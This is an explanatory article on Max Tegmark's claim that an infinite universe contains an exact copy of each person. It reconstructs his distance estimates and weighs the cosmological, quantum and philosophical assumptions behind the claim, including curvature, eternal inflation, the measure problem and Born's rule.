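# Tegmark's distant doppelgänger: the claim that an infinite universe contains an exact copy of you

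## What Tegmark claimed and how the distance is calculated

Tegmark's distant doppelgänger is the claim that an exact physical copy of you lives somewhere in space, if space is infinite and matter fills it everywhere in much the same way as here. The physicist Max Tegmark, then at the University of Pennsylvania, published the claim in 2003 and put the copy about 10^(10^28) metres away, a 1 followed by more zeros than your body has atoms. The copy lives in ordinary space under the same laws of physics, and the claim doesn't involve extra dimensions or quantum branching.

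The popular version, *Parallel Universes* (Scientific American, 2003), gives that number on its first page. Tegmark's longer technical chapter of the same title and year, written for a book honouring the physicist John Wheeler, gives 10^(10^29) metres instead.

The idea is much older than Tegmark's estimate of the distance. In 1872 the French revolutionary Louis-Auguste Blanqui argued in *L'Éternité par les astres*, which he wrote in prison, that a limited stock of elements in infinite space must form the same combinations repeatedly, including the same people. In his chapter, Tegmark also credits modern forerunners, including Brundrit, Ellis, and Garriga and Vilenkin.

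### Regions beyond the horizon

Light has had about 14 billion years to travel since the big bang, which limits how far anyone can see. Because space expanded while the light was travelling, the most distant visible objects are now about 4×10^26 metres, or 42 billion light-years, away. Tegmark calls the sphere of that radius around us our Hubble volume (many cosmologists use the term for a somewhat smaller region). Every other place in space has its own Hubble volume. Tegmark calls the regions of our own infinite space beyond our view the Level I multiverse, the lowest of four levels in his scheme. They have the same physical laws as ours but different initial conditions, meaning that matter started out in a different arrangement.

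Tegmark names two premises: space must be infinite, or at least large enough to reach the copy, and matter must continue throughout it at roughly the same average density. If an infinite space held only a single island of galaxies, there would be nobody outside that island. The second premise also requires the arrangement of matter to vary at random from place to place, because an infinite space full of identical gas clouds would contain no people. The technical chapter covers this by assuming that the universe is ergodic, which means that sampling many distant regions gives the same statistics as sampling many possible universes at one place.

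Both texts give distances for duplicates of three sizes.

| What has a duplicate | Magazine article | Technical chapter |
|---|---|---|
| You | 10^(10^28) m | 10^(10^29) m |
| A sphere of 100 light-years' radius around you | 10^(10^92) m | 10^(10^91) m |
| Our whole Hubble volume | 10^(10^118) m | 10^(10^115) m |

The two columns are not very consistent with each other. A Hubble volume is about 10^26 times as large as the 100-light-year sphere, so if the number of possible arrangements depends only on volume, the last two exponents in each column should differ by 26. They do in the magazine's column, but in the technical chapter's they differ by 24, without explanation, so the magazine's set is easier to reconstruct.

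The larger the matching region, the longer you and your duplicate are guaranteed to have the same experiences, because no influence travels faster than light. If everything within 100 light-years of your duplicate matches everything within 100 light-years of you, nothing from outside can reach either of you for a century, so you will both perceive the same things for that long (assuming that the laws of nature leave nothing to chance). A match that extends only a metre or so guarantees about three nanoseconds. After that, influences can arrive from the surroundings, which will almost always differ.

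The person at 10^(10^28) metres shares your physical state, including your memories, at one moment, and your lives may diverge immediately afterwards. Tegmark's opening example requires a match much larger than a body, because the twin lives on a planet called Earth, with mountains and cities, and has lived a life identical to yours up to the decision to stop reading.

You and your copy would see the same sky if you lived in duplicate Hubble volumes. If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, light now leaving points more than about 17 billion light-years away will never reach us, so nothing outside the matching region could ever make the two lives differ.

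### Counting the arrangements

Scientific American first illustrates the calculation with a simplified example, a two-dimensional universe with four slots that can each hold one particle or be empty. Two options for each slot give 2×2×2×2 = 16 possible arrangements. A four-by-four grid of such universes has room for each arrangement once, so the nearest duplicate should be roughly four universe-widths away.

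In the real universe, the slots come from quantum mechanics. A moving particle behaves as a wave and takes up about one wavelength of space, and under the Pauli exclusion principle two identical protons can't share a state. Hotter particles have shorter wavelengths and can pack more tightly, so counting the slots requires a maximum temperature. Tegmark sets it at 10^8 kelvin, several times hotter than the centre of the Sun. A proton at that temperature has a typical wavelength of just under 2×10^-13 metres, which is the spacing in the magazine's diagram. This is about a hundred times the width of a proton, although people sometimes loosely call the slots "proton-sized".

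A Hubble volume is 8×10^26 metres across. About 4×10^39 slots fit along that width. Cube the number, trim the corners to make a sphere, and the total is about 3×10^118 slots. Each is full or empty, so the number of configurations (distinguishable ways of arranging the matter in the region) is

N = 2^(10^118), or roughly 10^(10^118).

The technical chapter reports 10^115 slots at the same temperature, a figure that the wavelength does not reproduce.

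Now turn a number of regions into a distance. If all configurations are equally likely, you have to look through about N regions to find a given one. Regions fill a volume, and a ball that holds N of them is only about N^(1/3) regions across. (The toy universe was flat, so there it was the square root: 16 universes, four widths.) The technical chapter takes the cube root. The magazine's diagram leaves it out and simply multiplies N by the width of the universe. Both procedures give the same printed answer, which looks like a mistake until you see what a cube root does to a number of this kind:

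(10^(10^118))^(1/3) = 10^(10^118 / 3) ≈ 10^(10^117.5).

Taking the cube root divides the exponent by three, which makes little difference when the exponent has 118 zeros. Changing units matters even less. A light-year is about 10^16 metres, so converting from metres to light-years subtracts 16 from that same exponent. In *Against Recurrence #1* (2015), the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker does the calculation with ten possible contents for each slot instead of two and gets the same double exponent.

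The distance comes out the same in metres and in light-years, but most errors would also leave it unchanged, so this stability is less reassuring than it looks. Almost nothing affects the result except the number of independent details that have to match. If n yes-or-no details must match, there are 2^n possible combinations, and the nearest match is roughly 10^(n/10) metres away, since 2 is about 10^0.3 and taking the cube root divides the exponent by three.

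### The figure for a person

Neither 2003 text derives the distance to your own copy. Tegmark (2005), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, repeats 10^(10^29) metres with the same footnote about Hubble volumes, but doesn't show how he calculated the figure for a person. According to the SelfAwarePatterns blog review *Tegmark's Level I Multiverse* (2014), the figure also appears in his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Gussman (2020), in *A Profusion Of Place*, a critical essay on the book, cites page 119 for the figure but mistakenly gives it as a number of universes. The number is so large that this error makes no practical difference. The calculation below is a reconstruction, and Tegmark may have reached his numbers another way.

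Using the same slots for a human body gives a distance that is too large. A body takes up about 0.07 cubic metres, which has room for about 9×10^36 slots. That puts the nearest copy roughly 10^(10^36) metres away, far beyond either printed figure. The distance is too large because the count includes arrangements that no body could have. In a typical arrangement, protons fill half the slots, and a person packed that densely would weigh about seven million tonnes.

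Counting particles works better. A 70-kilogram person contains about 4×10^28 protons and neutrons. If each carries one yes-or-no detail, and the result is rounded as freely as Tegmark rounds for the Hubble volume, it matches the magazine's 10^(10^28). In *Life Is a Braid in Spacetime*, published in Nautilus, Tegmark estimates that the body contains roughly 10^29 quarks and electrons, which would explain the 29 in the technical chapter's figure.

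More careful counts give a similar top exponent, although allowing one yes or no per particle sounds arbitrary when a particle has far more than two places to be. The number of ways to distribute 4×10^28 particles over 9×10^36 slots corresponds to about 10^30 yes-or-no details, and so to a distance of about 10^(10^29) metres. Another check is thermal entropy, which measures how many microscopic states are compatible with the same warm object. For 70 kilograms of water, it is about 3×10^28 bits. A top exponent of 28 or 29 is therefore reasonable for a copy exact down to its molecules.

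Two more counts, meant only as illustrations, show how much the result depends on how exact the copy must be. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a human body, the limit is about 10^45 bits. A much coarser copy might match you only in the connections between your brain cells. There are perhaps 10^15 of these, each either present or absent.

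| What has to match | Yes-or-no details | Rough distance to the nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the Bekenstein limit allows | 10^45 | 10^(10^44) m |
| Every slot in the body's volume, full or empty | 9×10^36 | 10^(10^36) m |
| The placing of every proton and neutron | 10^30 | 10^(10^29) m |
| The thermal state of the body | 3×10^28 | 10^(3×10^27) m |
| The brain's connections | 10^15 | 10^(10^14) m |

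The person in the last row would presumably still remember your childhood, since long-term memories are usually thought to be stored in those connections. In every other row, most of the distance comes from requiring a match in details that you could never notice.

### Does our arrangement have to repeat?

For the final step, Scientific American states without qualification that a box of N Hubble volumes exhausts all the possibilities, and that beyond it "universes—including ours—must repeat". This combines two different arguments, and only one of them shows that repetition is necessary.

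By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of seventeen toy universes must be alike, because there are only sixteen possible arrangements. The principle does not determine which two. Sixteen of them could be empty while the seventeenth, with all four slots full, has no duplicate. Even among infinitely many regions, a particular one may have no duplicate. Rucker gives the example of the set 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on through the even numbers, which is infinite but contains no odd number other than 3.

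To conclude that *your* arrangement repeats, you need a probability. Suppose that each region takes one of the N configurations at random, all equally likely, and independently of the other regions. (What such probabilities mean across infinitely many regions is a difficulty of its own, the measure problem.) The chance that a single region fails to match yours is 1 − 1/N. The chance that N regions all fail is

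(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

So a box of N regions, which supposedly contains every possible configuration, lacks any given one about 37% of the time. For the toy universe, with N = 16, the figure is 36%. N regions contain one match *on average*, so the technical chapter uses the term "expected distance". Rucker calculates that with ten times as many regions, the chance of a match passes 99.99%. As the number of regions grows without limit, the chance of finding no match falls to zero.

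This argument supports nearly everything Tegmark claims, but only if the regions are sufficiently independent and the probability of a match in each does not fall towards zero with distance. The pigeonhole principle needs neither condition, but it shows only that some regions match each other, and yours may not be among them.

### Why the nearest copy should be closer

Assuming that all arrangements are equally likely made the arithmetic easy, but the assumption is plainly false. *Are There Parallel Universes?* (2008), MIT lecture notes for high-school students, says that some arrangements are very unlikely to form, such as all the air in a room rushing away from the person in it. That example is compatible with equal likelihood, because such a room corresponds to very few of the possible arrangements of molecules. But if every configuration of a Hubble volume were equally likely, nearly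 every Hubble volume would have about half its slots full. Tegmark notes that ours has about 10^80 protons, though by his own count it has room for 10^115. Matter in the early universe was spread thinly and almost evenly, with density variations of about one part in 100,000, and galaxies grew from those variations.

The distance can also be estimated without assuming that all arrangements are equally likely. If a region has probability p of matching ours, the nearest match lies about (1/p)^(1/3) region-widths away. Equal likelihood means that p is 1/N, and any process that favours regions like ours raises p and brings the copy nearer. For example, if the number of protons is fixed at 10^80 and they are scattered at random over the magazine's 10^118 slots, the distance to a duplicate Hubble volume drops from about 10^(10^118) to about 10^(10^81), counting protons alone. Tegmark calls his estimates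 "extremely conservative", and this example is a fair indication of how conservative they are. The reasoning assumes that our region is a fairly typical product of the process. If it were very unusual, p could be smaller than 1/N and the copy farther away.

Both 2003 texts apply the same reasoning to people. Tegmark writes that your nearest copy is probably much closer than the printed distance, because planet formation and biological evolution operate everywhere and make a copy more likely. Our Hubble volume alone probably has at least 10^20 habitable planets. That number by itself barely changes the distance, since an extra 10^20 chances per region shortens it by a factor of about 10^7, which subtracts only 7 from an exponent of 10^28. The larger effect is that a planet with suitable chemistry is enormously more likely to produce a human being than a random scatter of particles is.

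How much closer the copy is depends on how exact it has to be. Evolution can produce bodies like yours, but no biological process makes another person's molecules jostle exactly as yours do. For a copy exact in that sense, some 3×10^28 bits must still match by chance, and the distance stays at around 10^(3×10^27) metres whatever happens on planets. That is far nearer than 10^(10^28) metres, though the top exponent barely changes.

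Both texts describe the people on those other planets as having your appearance, name and memories. The nearest such person could be much closer than even 10^(10^14) metres, because the brain's connections do not all vary independently. Genes and experience shape many of them together. A better estimate would require the probability that a habitable planet produces such a person, which neither text gives.

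## Whether the copies must exist

Copies can exist at those distances only if space extends that far. Tegmark presents the copy as a plain prediction of the standard cosmological model, but cosmologists can test that model only on the region they can see. An exact copy of you also requires that space be large enough and that a region of space have a limited number of possible histories. Tegmark also claims that your copies live out every alternative to your life and that they share your memories. Each of these bolder claims depends on a further assumption.

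### The size and shape of space

If space has the same positive curvature everywhere ("closed"), it closes up like the surface of a sphere and is finite. If it is flat or negatively curved ("open"), its simplest form is infinite. Cosmologists measure curvature with a number called Ω_K, which is zero for flat space, above zero for open space and below zero for closed space.

Recent measurements put Ω_K close to zero, slightly on the open side. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combine data from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies and quasars from Arizona, with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. They find Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard deviations from flat. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds a difference from flat of 2.4 standard deviations, which drops below two with a different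 analysis of the microwave background. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, leave out the microwave background and get values between 0.22 and 0.33, with errors of 0.1 or more. When they exclude the nearer supernovae, one of their three supernova samples gives a value on the closed side instead. Earlier microwave data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, had favored a closed universe.

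The lean towards open space is weak evidence. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All Ok*, trace it to galaxy surveys implying a slightly higher expansion rate today than the microwave background does. A fit that allows curvature turns this difference into an Ω_K of about 0.002. Adame and colleagues find that a change in dark energy over time would account for the difference somewhat better than curvature does.

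Even a measured curvature of exactly zero would not prove that space is infinite. Instruments have limited precision, so a finite, spherical space would look flat if it were large enough. Inflation, the rapid early expansion that most cosmologists think occurred, would also leave a random apparent curvature of up to about 0.0001 in any region like ours, according to the *CMB-S4 Science Book, First Edition* (2016). Below that level, a measurement would mostly reflect local unevenness and reveal little about space as a whole.

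Flat space can also be finite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that curvature settles whether space is infinite. Flat three-dimensional space can take 18 overall forms. One goes on for ever in every direction, and the other 17 join up with themselves in some way. Ten of those are finite in every direction, and the simplest of the ten works like a video game in which anyone who leaves by the right-hand edge comes back in at the left. Negatively curved space can be finite too, so confirming that the universe is negatively curved wouldn't prove it infinite either.

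In a universe of this kind, light can travel all the way around and show you an image of yourself. Copi and colleagues call these images "clones", but they all show the same person, so they are not duplicates in Tegmark's sense. The microwave background reaches us from a sphere nearly 9×10^26 metres across. If our nearest clone were closer than that, our sphere and the clone's would intersect in a circle, and we would see the same pattern of warm and cool spots around two different circles in the sky. Searches of data from the WMAP satellite found no such pairs, which puts the nearest clone beyond 98.5% of the sphere's diameter. For a few topologies, the Planck team raised the limit to 103%.

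These searches detect only loops that pass through our own location, and in some flat topologies the shortest loop elsewhere could be one-sixth as long as the shortest one through ours. The Planck team's statistical search covered only two topologies.

If space wraps around, a loop that starts and ends at our position is probably at least about 10^27 metres long. The minimum is larger if space is a sphere. If Ω_K were about −0.0012, which is three standard deviations to the closed side of the DESI result, the far side of the universe would be about 10^28 metres away. Tegmark's argument requires a distance of 10^(10^28) metres, a number with about ten thousand trillion trillion digits, compared with 29 digits for the minimum.

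The evidence that matter continues beyond what we can see has the same limitation. Tegmark reports that the mass inside a sphere varies from place to place by roughly 100% for spheres with a radius of 3×10^23 metres, by 1% at 10^25 metres, and by about one part in 100,000 at the edge of what we can see. This rules out an island of galaxies whose edge we could see, but an island a million times wider than our view would look the same to us as an endless universe.

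### Why inflation would have to be eternal

The case for a large enough space therefore comes from theory, and mostly from inflation. Theorists measure inflation in e-foldings, each of which multiplies distances by e, about 2.718. Guth and Nomura (2012), in *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?*, take the last 40 to 60 e-foldings to be the part that left visible traces. Stretching space to 10^(10^28) metres would take

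ln(10^(10^28)) ≈ 2.3×10^28 e-foldings.

The size of the patch that inflation began with hardly matters, since it changes this total by a hundred or so.

In the simplest models, inflation is extremely unlikely to last that long and then stop everywhere. Dubovsky, Senatore and Villadoro (2008), in *The Volume of the Universe after Inflation and de Sitter Entropy*, calculated how much space these models produce. They found a sharp transition between inflation that ends everywhere, leaving a finite volume, and inflation that may continue somewhere forever, making the volume infinite. A finite volume is extremely unlikely after more than S/6 e-foldings, where S is the entropy of the inflating space.

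S is larger when inflation is slower. At the fastest rate that observations now allow, S is about 10^11, so the cap is some tens of billions of e-foldings, far short of 2×10^28. Much slower inflation would raise the cap enough, so the calculation doesn't strictly exclude a finite universe of the required size. But nobody has a reason to expect inflation to last that long and then stop. In practice, Tegmark's claim depends on space being infinite, either from the beginning or because inflation is eternal.

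In *The Case for Parallel Universes*, Vilenkin and Tegmark describe how eternal inflation works. Random quantum events end inflation in one spot after another. Each spot becomes a growing bubble of ordinary space, and we live in one of them. The space between the bubbles keeps inflating and makes room for more bubbles.

A bubble that starts out microscopic can contain infinite space because clocks inside and outside it define "now" differently. Inside the bubble, the natural clock is the density of matter, which falls as space expands. According to *Many worlds in one* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2001), the places that share one density form an infinite surface. By a clock outside the bubble, places farther along that surface reach that density later, and because the bubble grows forever, the surface has no end.

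Coule objects in *Is there paradox with infinite space?* that an outside observer would always find the bubble finite. Coule also argues that a finite beginning can't lead to an infinite space, and that inflation must have had such a beginning because it cannot stretch back infinitely into the past. But the bubble's infinity comes from an endless future, which a limit on the past doesn't affect. Coule's argument does show that your copies exist "now" only under one choice of clock. If inflation never ends, they exist somewhere in space and time whichever clock is used.

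Dubovsky and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, based on a comparison with black holes. Physicists have concluded that no single description covers both the inside and the outside of a black hole indefinitely, and inflating space has a similar horizon. If the comparison holds, a description of very distant regions might repeat information already present nearby, and counting those regions as extra places where copies live could be a mistake. Dubovsky and colleagues allow that this may push the comparison too far.

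Guth and Nomura calculate that a measurement of closed curvature beyond about 0.0001 would exclude eternal inflation, at least as physicists currently understand it. Kleban and Schillo (2012), in *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation*, reach a similar conclusion, though they note that inflation might end in some way that nobody has modelled. Open curvature of the same size would suggest that our region began as a bubble. Current measurements lean towards open curvature, which would support Tegmark's case if the lean persists. Tegmark concedes that inflation may be wrong, or not eternal, but would still bet his life savings on a multiverse. He later came to doubt that anything physical is infinite.

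### How many histories a region can have

Suppose that space is infinite. If a region can develop in unlimited ways, every region might still be unique.

George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit argued for repetition in *Life in the Infinite Universe* (1979). *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (Soler Gil and Alfonseca, 2013) reconstructs their argument using classical physics, in which quantities such as position vary continuously. An infinite uniform universe has infinitely many planets. Life arose here, and Ellis and Brundrit assume that slightly different conditions would also have produced it, so the chance of life on a planet is above zero. DNA molecules can't be arbitrarily long, so the number of possible genomes is finite, and each genome with some chance of arising arises infinitely often. The argument therefore implies that people with your genes exist on planets with histories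 much like ours, but not that any of them is an exact copy of you, because continuous quantities need never match exactly.

Garriga and Vilenkin use quantum theory to derive identical histories. They divide our observable region, from the time the universe became transparent until today, into small cells of space and time. Within each cell, they sort quantities such as energy and charge into bins. A history is then a list of the bins for every cell. The number of possible histories is finite because quantum theory limits how small the cells and bins can usefully be. Histories described too finely interfere with one another and no longer have separate probabilities. Classical physics has no such limit, so ever smaller cells and bins would keep giving new histories. There are at most about e^(10^244) histories with the smallest cells that might make sense, and fewer than e^(10^150) with cells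 the size of atoms.

The copies are "identical" only in a slightly loose sense. A quantum system with finitely many fully distinguishable states can still be in infinitely many superpositions of them, and no practical test can distinguish superpositions that are close enough. The argument therefore gives copies that match you as closely as you like.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca's main objection to the 1979 argument is that there are more possible classical histories than planets. You could number the planets 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such list could include every possible history, so every planet could have a different one. The objection holds for exact duplicates but not for near ones, which need only a probability above zero. If you pick infinitely many random numbers between 0 and 1, they may all be different, but infinitely many will lie within a millionth of the first.

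Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that the probability is zero, since histories close to ours fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities. They assume that all parts of that space are equally likely, which is impossible because the probabilities could not add up to one. The assumption also poorly describes the early universe, where densities were nearly uniform and large departures from the average were rare.

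They also appeal to chaos. Small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, and the uncertainty principle, they say, guarantees some difference at the start, so no two histories can stay similar. Chaos does make near-duplicates rarer. If differences doubled every day, the initial differences between two worlds would have to be 2^365 times smaller for the worlds to stay equally similar for a year. But that factor is finite, and an infinite space contains infinitely many pairs of worlds that start that close to identical. Quantum uncertainty even supports the case for copies, because if differences below a certain size have no physical meaning, a region can start in only finitely many distinguishable ways.

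Soler Gil and Alfonseca argue against Garriga and Vilenkin that expansion may keep adding bins, so that histories diverge without limit. That would matter for a claim about the endless future, but Garriga and Vilenkin's claim concerns histories up to the present, and the number of histories is finite at any given age.

Gravity is the harder problem. Limited energy normally limits how dense a region can be, but gravitational energy can be negative, so matter can reach any density if gravity offsets its energy, as happens inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin treat all densities above an extreme value as the same, because no observer would notice the difference. Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that every history passed through the big bang, and that the Earth circles the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Neither example is decisive, because Garriga and Vilenkin start their histories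 long after the big bang, and the black hole's pull on us depends on its mass, whatever is going on inside it.

Even so, the finite count depends on a decision about what to ignore. Garriga and Vilenkin support the count with holographic bounds, which limit a region's entropy according to its surface area, but these are conjectures until physicists have an accepted quantum theory of gravity. This problem affects a copy of our whole observable region much more than a copy of you, since your body contains no black holes.

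Coule also doubts repetition, on the grounds that life is too complicated. Even simple grid-based programs called cellular automata have more possible rules than the visible universe has quantum states. But anyone who follows a rule has to store it somewhere, and a region with finitely many states can store only finitely many rules.

### Every version of your life

Tegmark writes in his magazine article that your copies "play out every possible permutation of your life choices". The physicist Brian Greene makes a similar claim in *The Hidden Reality* (2011), where some of your doppelgängers are people you would be afraid to meet. In *Evil Twins and the Multiverse*, Satta (2019) is willing to accept exact duplicates whose lives match yours from start to finish, but objects to the claim that you have evil twins.

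Satta argues that "possible" can mean either what we can imagine, given what we know, or what can physically happen. We can imagine a tiger giving birth to a goat, or picking the lock of its cage and building a houseboat. Neither story clearly breaks the laws of quantum mechanics, but what we know of animals suggests that neither happens anywhere. In the same way, perhaps nobody with exactly your past could become a serial killer tomorrow.

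Greene answers sceptics that the arrangement of a system's particles fixes everything about it. Satta replies that this could be true without settling which arrangements can follow which.

Garriga and Vilenkin take the opposite view. They say that in quantum theory every history permitted by the exact conservation laws has some probability, so each one happens in infinitely many regions. In some of these regions Al Gore is President and Elvis is alive. On this view, zoology describes what tigers nearly always do. Observations of real tigers can't refute it, because no number of tigers behaving normally would show whether the probability of an exception is zero or one in 10^(10^20).

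Satta is right that infinite space and evenly spread matter alone don't establish the stronger claim. That claim also needs a premise from quantum theory, that anything the conservation laws permit has some chance of happening. Many physicists would accept this as a working rule, but nobody has derived it for anything as complicated as a tiger. "Every conceivable" choice is too strong in any case, since you can conceive of lives that would violate the conservation of energy.

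Everyday variations require much less. Two people in the same physical state can start to live different lives because a phone rings in one kitchen and not in the other. The case for copies who took another job or stopped reading this page is therefore about as strong as the case for exact copies.

### Whether the copy has your mind

Tegmark also assumes that a physical duplicate of you is a mental duplicate. Philosophers call this supervenience, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. The sociologist Douglas Porpora attacked the assumption in 2013 with an argument about numbers. Curtis (2015) quotes that argument in full and tries to refute it in *On There Being Infinitely Many Thinkable Thoughts*.

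Porpora starts by supposing that only finitely many thoughts are possible. There would then be a largest integer anyone can think of, which he calls N. But if we can think of N, we can think of N + 1, so N was not the largest. Porpora concludes that there are infinitely many possible thoughts. If a region has only finitely many physical states, those states can't determine which of infinitely many thoughts its inhabitants are having, so two physically identical regions could contain different minds.

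Curtis first questions the phrase "the largest thinkable integer". Thinking of a number means referring to it in some way, and descriptions that mention reference can be self-defeating. The standard example is Berry's paradox, which concerns "the least integer that cannot be referred to in fewer than one hundred syllables". That description has fewer than one hundred syllables itself, so it would contradict itself if it referred to any number. Curtis then makes a parallel argument about the largest number that anyone on Earth will ever think of. Porpora's reasoning would imply that people will think infinitely many thoughts before the Earth is destroyed, which is plainly false.

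Curtis's other reply separates two ways of counting thoughts. The narrow content of a thought is the description in the thinker's head, while its wide content also depends on what that description picks out in the world. In an imaginary endless row of sealed rooms, the person in the first room thinks "1 is odd". All the others are in the same physical state as one another, each thinking "the integer one greater than the one my left-hand neighbour is thinking of is odd". Each person's thought is about a different number, so there are infinitely many wide contents but only two narrow ones, matching the two physical states. Someone who believes in supervenience can accept infinitely many wide thoughts, since the differences lie outside the head. Only narrow thoughts have to be finite in number, and in the narrow sense, thinking of "N + 1" means having a description in mind without any particular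 number attached.

Porpora has since answered that Berry's paradox defeats Curtis's parallel argument but not the original. The reply from wide and narrow content doesn't rely on the paradox, so it holds even if he is right. It is also the stronger reply, because a brain of limited size can hold descriptions only up to some length, and Porpora hasn't shown that such a brain could tell infinitely many numbers apart.

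Both authors mistakenly put your nearest duplicate about 10^(10^115) metres away, which is Tegmark's figure for a duplicate of the entire Hubble volume. In the same chapter, his figure for a duplicate of one person is 10^(10^29) metres. The mistake doesn't affect either philosophical argument, because both are about whole Hubble volumes.

Tegmark could also rely on a weaker form of supervenience. Someone who thinks the mind is not physical may still hold that the laws of nature link the same brain states to the same experiences everywhere. In that case, your distant copy would have your memories too.

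## Probability when you have infinitely many copies

If your copies share your memories, you can't work out from those memories which copy you are. Tegmark argues in his technical chapter that you therefore couldn't predict your own future even if you knew everything about the cosmos. A complete map of space would show every copy of you and what happens to each one next. It might show the phone ringing a minute from now for some copies but not others. You couldn't find yourself on the map, because every copy has the same evidence about where they are. The best you could do is work out what fraction of the copies get a call and treat that as your own probability of getting one.

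If you don't know which of your copies you are, you have what philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. Tegmark concludes that this rules out the traditional notion of determinism, which slightly overstates the case. The laws of physics could still fix every event in the universe, but you couldn't use a complete description of those events to predict what will happen to you.

### Why counting fails

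With infinitely many copies of you, infinitely many get a call and infinitely many don't. Infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, so the fraction of copies who get a call is undefined until someone specifies how to count them.

Whole numbers show the difficulty, because the fraction that are even depends on the order in which you list them. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are even. If you list two odd numbers for every even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, only a third are even. Every whole number still appears exactly once, because neither the odd nor the even numbers run out. Tegmark's example is alphabetical order, which begins 1, 10, 100, 1000 and looks almost entirely even, although that list would never reach 2.

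People in space, unlike numbers on a list, have distances between them, which suggests a natural way to count them. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, take the ratio inside a finite sphere and let the sphere grow. In a uniform space, the ratio approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where the sphere is centred, because moving the centre only changes which regions near the edge are included, and their share of the volume shrinks towards zero. The limit is well defined even for exact copies of you, though the sphere would have to grow far beyond 10^(10^28) metres before the ratio meant much.

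Physicists call a rule of this kind a measure. They have not agreed on one for eternal inflation, and this is known as the measure problem. A sphere centred here can grow forever without leaving our own bubble, since the bubble is infinite when seen from inside, so it never reaches the others. The obvious alternative is to count everything that has happened in all the bubbles up to some date, then make the date later and later. But inflating space grows exponentially, so most bubbles are young whatever date you choose.

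Suppose that the number of bubbles doubles every billion years, and that each bubble produces one civilization when it is 10 billion years old and another at 11 billion. If you count bubble by bubble, early and late civilizations are equally common. If you instead count all the civilizations that have arisen by a given time on some clock, the early ones outnumber the late ones by two to one, however late that time is, because half the bubbles old enough for an early civilization are too young for a late one. A different clock would give a different ratio, and relativity doesn't single out one clock as correct.

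Tegmark calls the problem mild and treatable within one infinite space but severe across bubbles. Even the mild version leaves open why probabilities should be weighted by volume. A finite space that wraps around looks exactly the same to its inhabitants as an infinite space that repeats one pattern forever. Tegmark asks why the finite space should get zero weight just because its volume is infinitely smaller.

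### When a quantum experiment has copies

In quantum theory, each possible result of a measurement has a number called an amplitude, and Born's rule says that the result's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. Page (2010), in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, argues that the rule isn't enough to give probabilities once an experiment has copies. Physicists apply it to yes-or-no questions about a definite system, such as whether the detector in this laboratory reads 1. (Mathematically, such a question is a projection operator.) If identical laboratories exist at A and B and you don't know which one you are in, "does my detector read 1?" isn't specifically about the detector at A or the one at B.

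Page's proof uses a universe in which one of the two laboratories always gets the result 1 and the other gets 2. Its quantum state combines the two ways this can happen:

b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩.

Laboratory A reads 1 with probability |b₁₂|², and B reads 1 with probability |b₂₁|². Since you could be in either, your chance of seeing 1 should be some average of these. To obey Born's rule, that chance would have to come from a single fixed yes-or-no question about the pair. But for every such question, there is at least one state in which the answer is certain to be yes. In that state you would be certain to see 1, even though one laboratory always reads 2 and you could be in it.

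Several replacements would work, but they give different probabilities. Suppose a quantum event produces, with equal probability, a small universe whose one observer sees red or a large universe whose nine observers all see blue. Page's "volume weighting" compares the expected numbers of observations, 0.5 red and 4.5 blue, and gives you a 10% chance of seeing red. "Observational averaging" averages the fraction of observers who see red in each universe, which gives 50%. Both universes are finite, so part of the measure problem would remain even if space were finite.

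Other physicists deny that Born's rule has failed. *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology* (2010) recovers Page's probabilities by allowing a broader class of measurements than projection operators. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle keep the rule for statements about the universe as a whole and add a separate assumption about which copy is you. The disagreement is partly about what "Born's rule" should mean, because Srednicki and Hartle accept Page's main point that you can't learn from the quantum state which copy you are. *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014) nevertheless repeats the claim that the rule fails.

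In *Born in an Infinite Universe* (2012), Aguirre and Tegmark argue that the copies can replace Born's rule. In their example, an experimenter prepares a particle so that the rule gives a probability p of finding its spin up rather than down. In infinite space, infinitely many identical experimenters do the same.

Take N of these experiments. Their joint quantum state has 2^N terms, one for each possible list of results, so three experiments give eight terms, from down-down-down to up-up-up. A term with n ups has a squared amplitude of p^n(1−p)^(N−n). If N is finite, you need Born's rule to weight the terms, and you then need to count copies within each term to find your chance of being one who sees "up". Together the two steps return the usual answer:

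Σ (N choose n) p^n (1−p)^(N−n) × n/N = p.

Aguirre and Tegmark then let N grow. They define a "confusion operator", which picks out the terms where the fraction of ups differs from p by more than a small margin ε. The total squared amplitude of those terms is at most 2e^(−2ε²N). For a million copies and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3×10^-87, and in the infinite limit it is zero. If you discard those terms, a fraction p of the copies see "up" in every remaining term. Your chance of seeing "up" is then your chance of being one of those copies, so quantum uncertainty becomes uncertainty about where you are.

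This also avoids an old difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every term is real. If "up" has a probability of 0.001 and someone repeats the measurement ten times, there are 1,024 terms, and in most of them roughly half the results are up. Counting terms equally therefore doesn't give the correct probability of 0.001, but counting copies within a term does.

The argument has four main assumptions. The first two are that space is infinite and statistically uniform, and that a region has finitely many distinguishable states, so exact replicas of the experiment exist. The third is that the rule for counting copies doesn't depend on how a spin measurement turns out. The fourth is that two quantum states are the same if their difference has a squared amplitude of zero.

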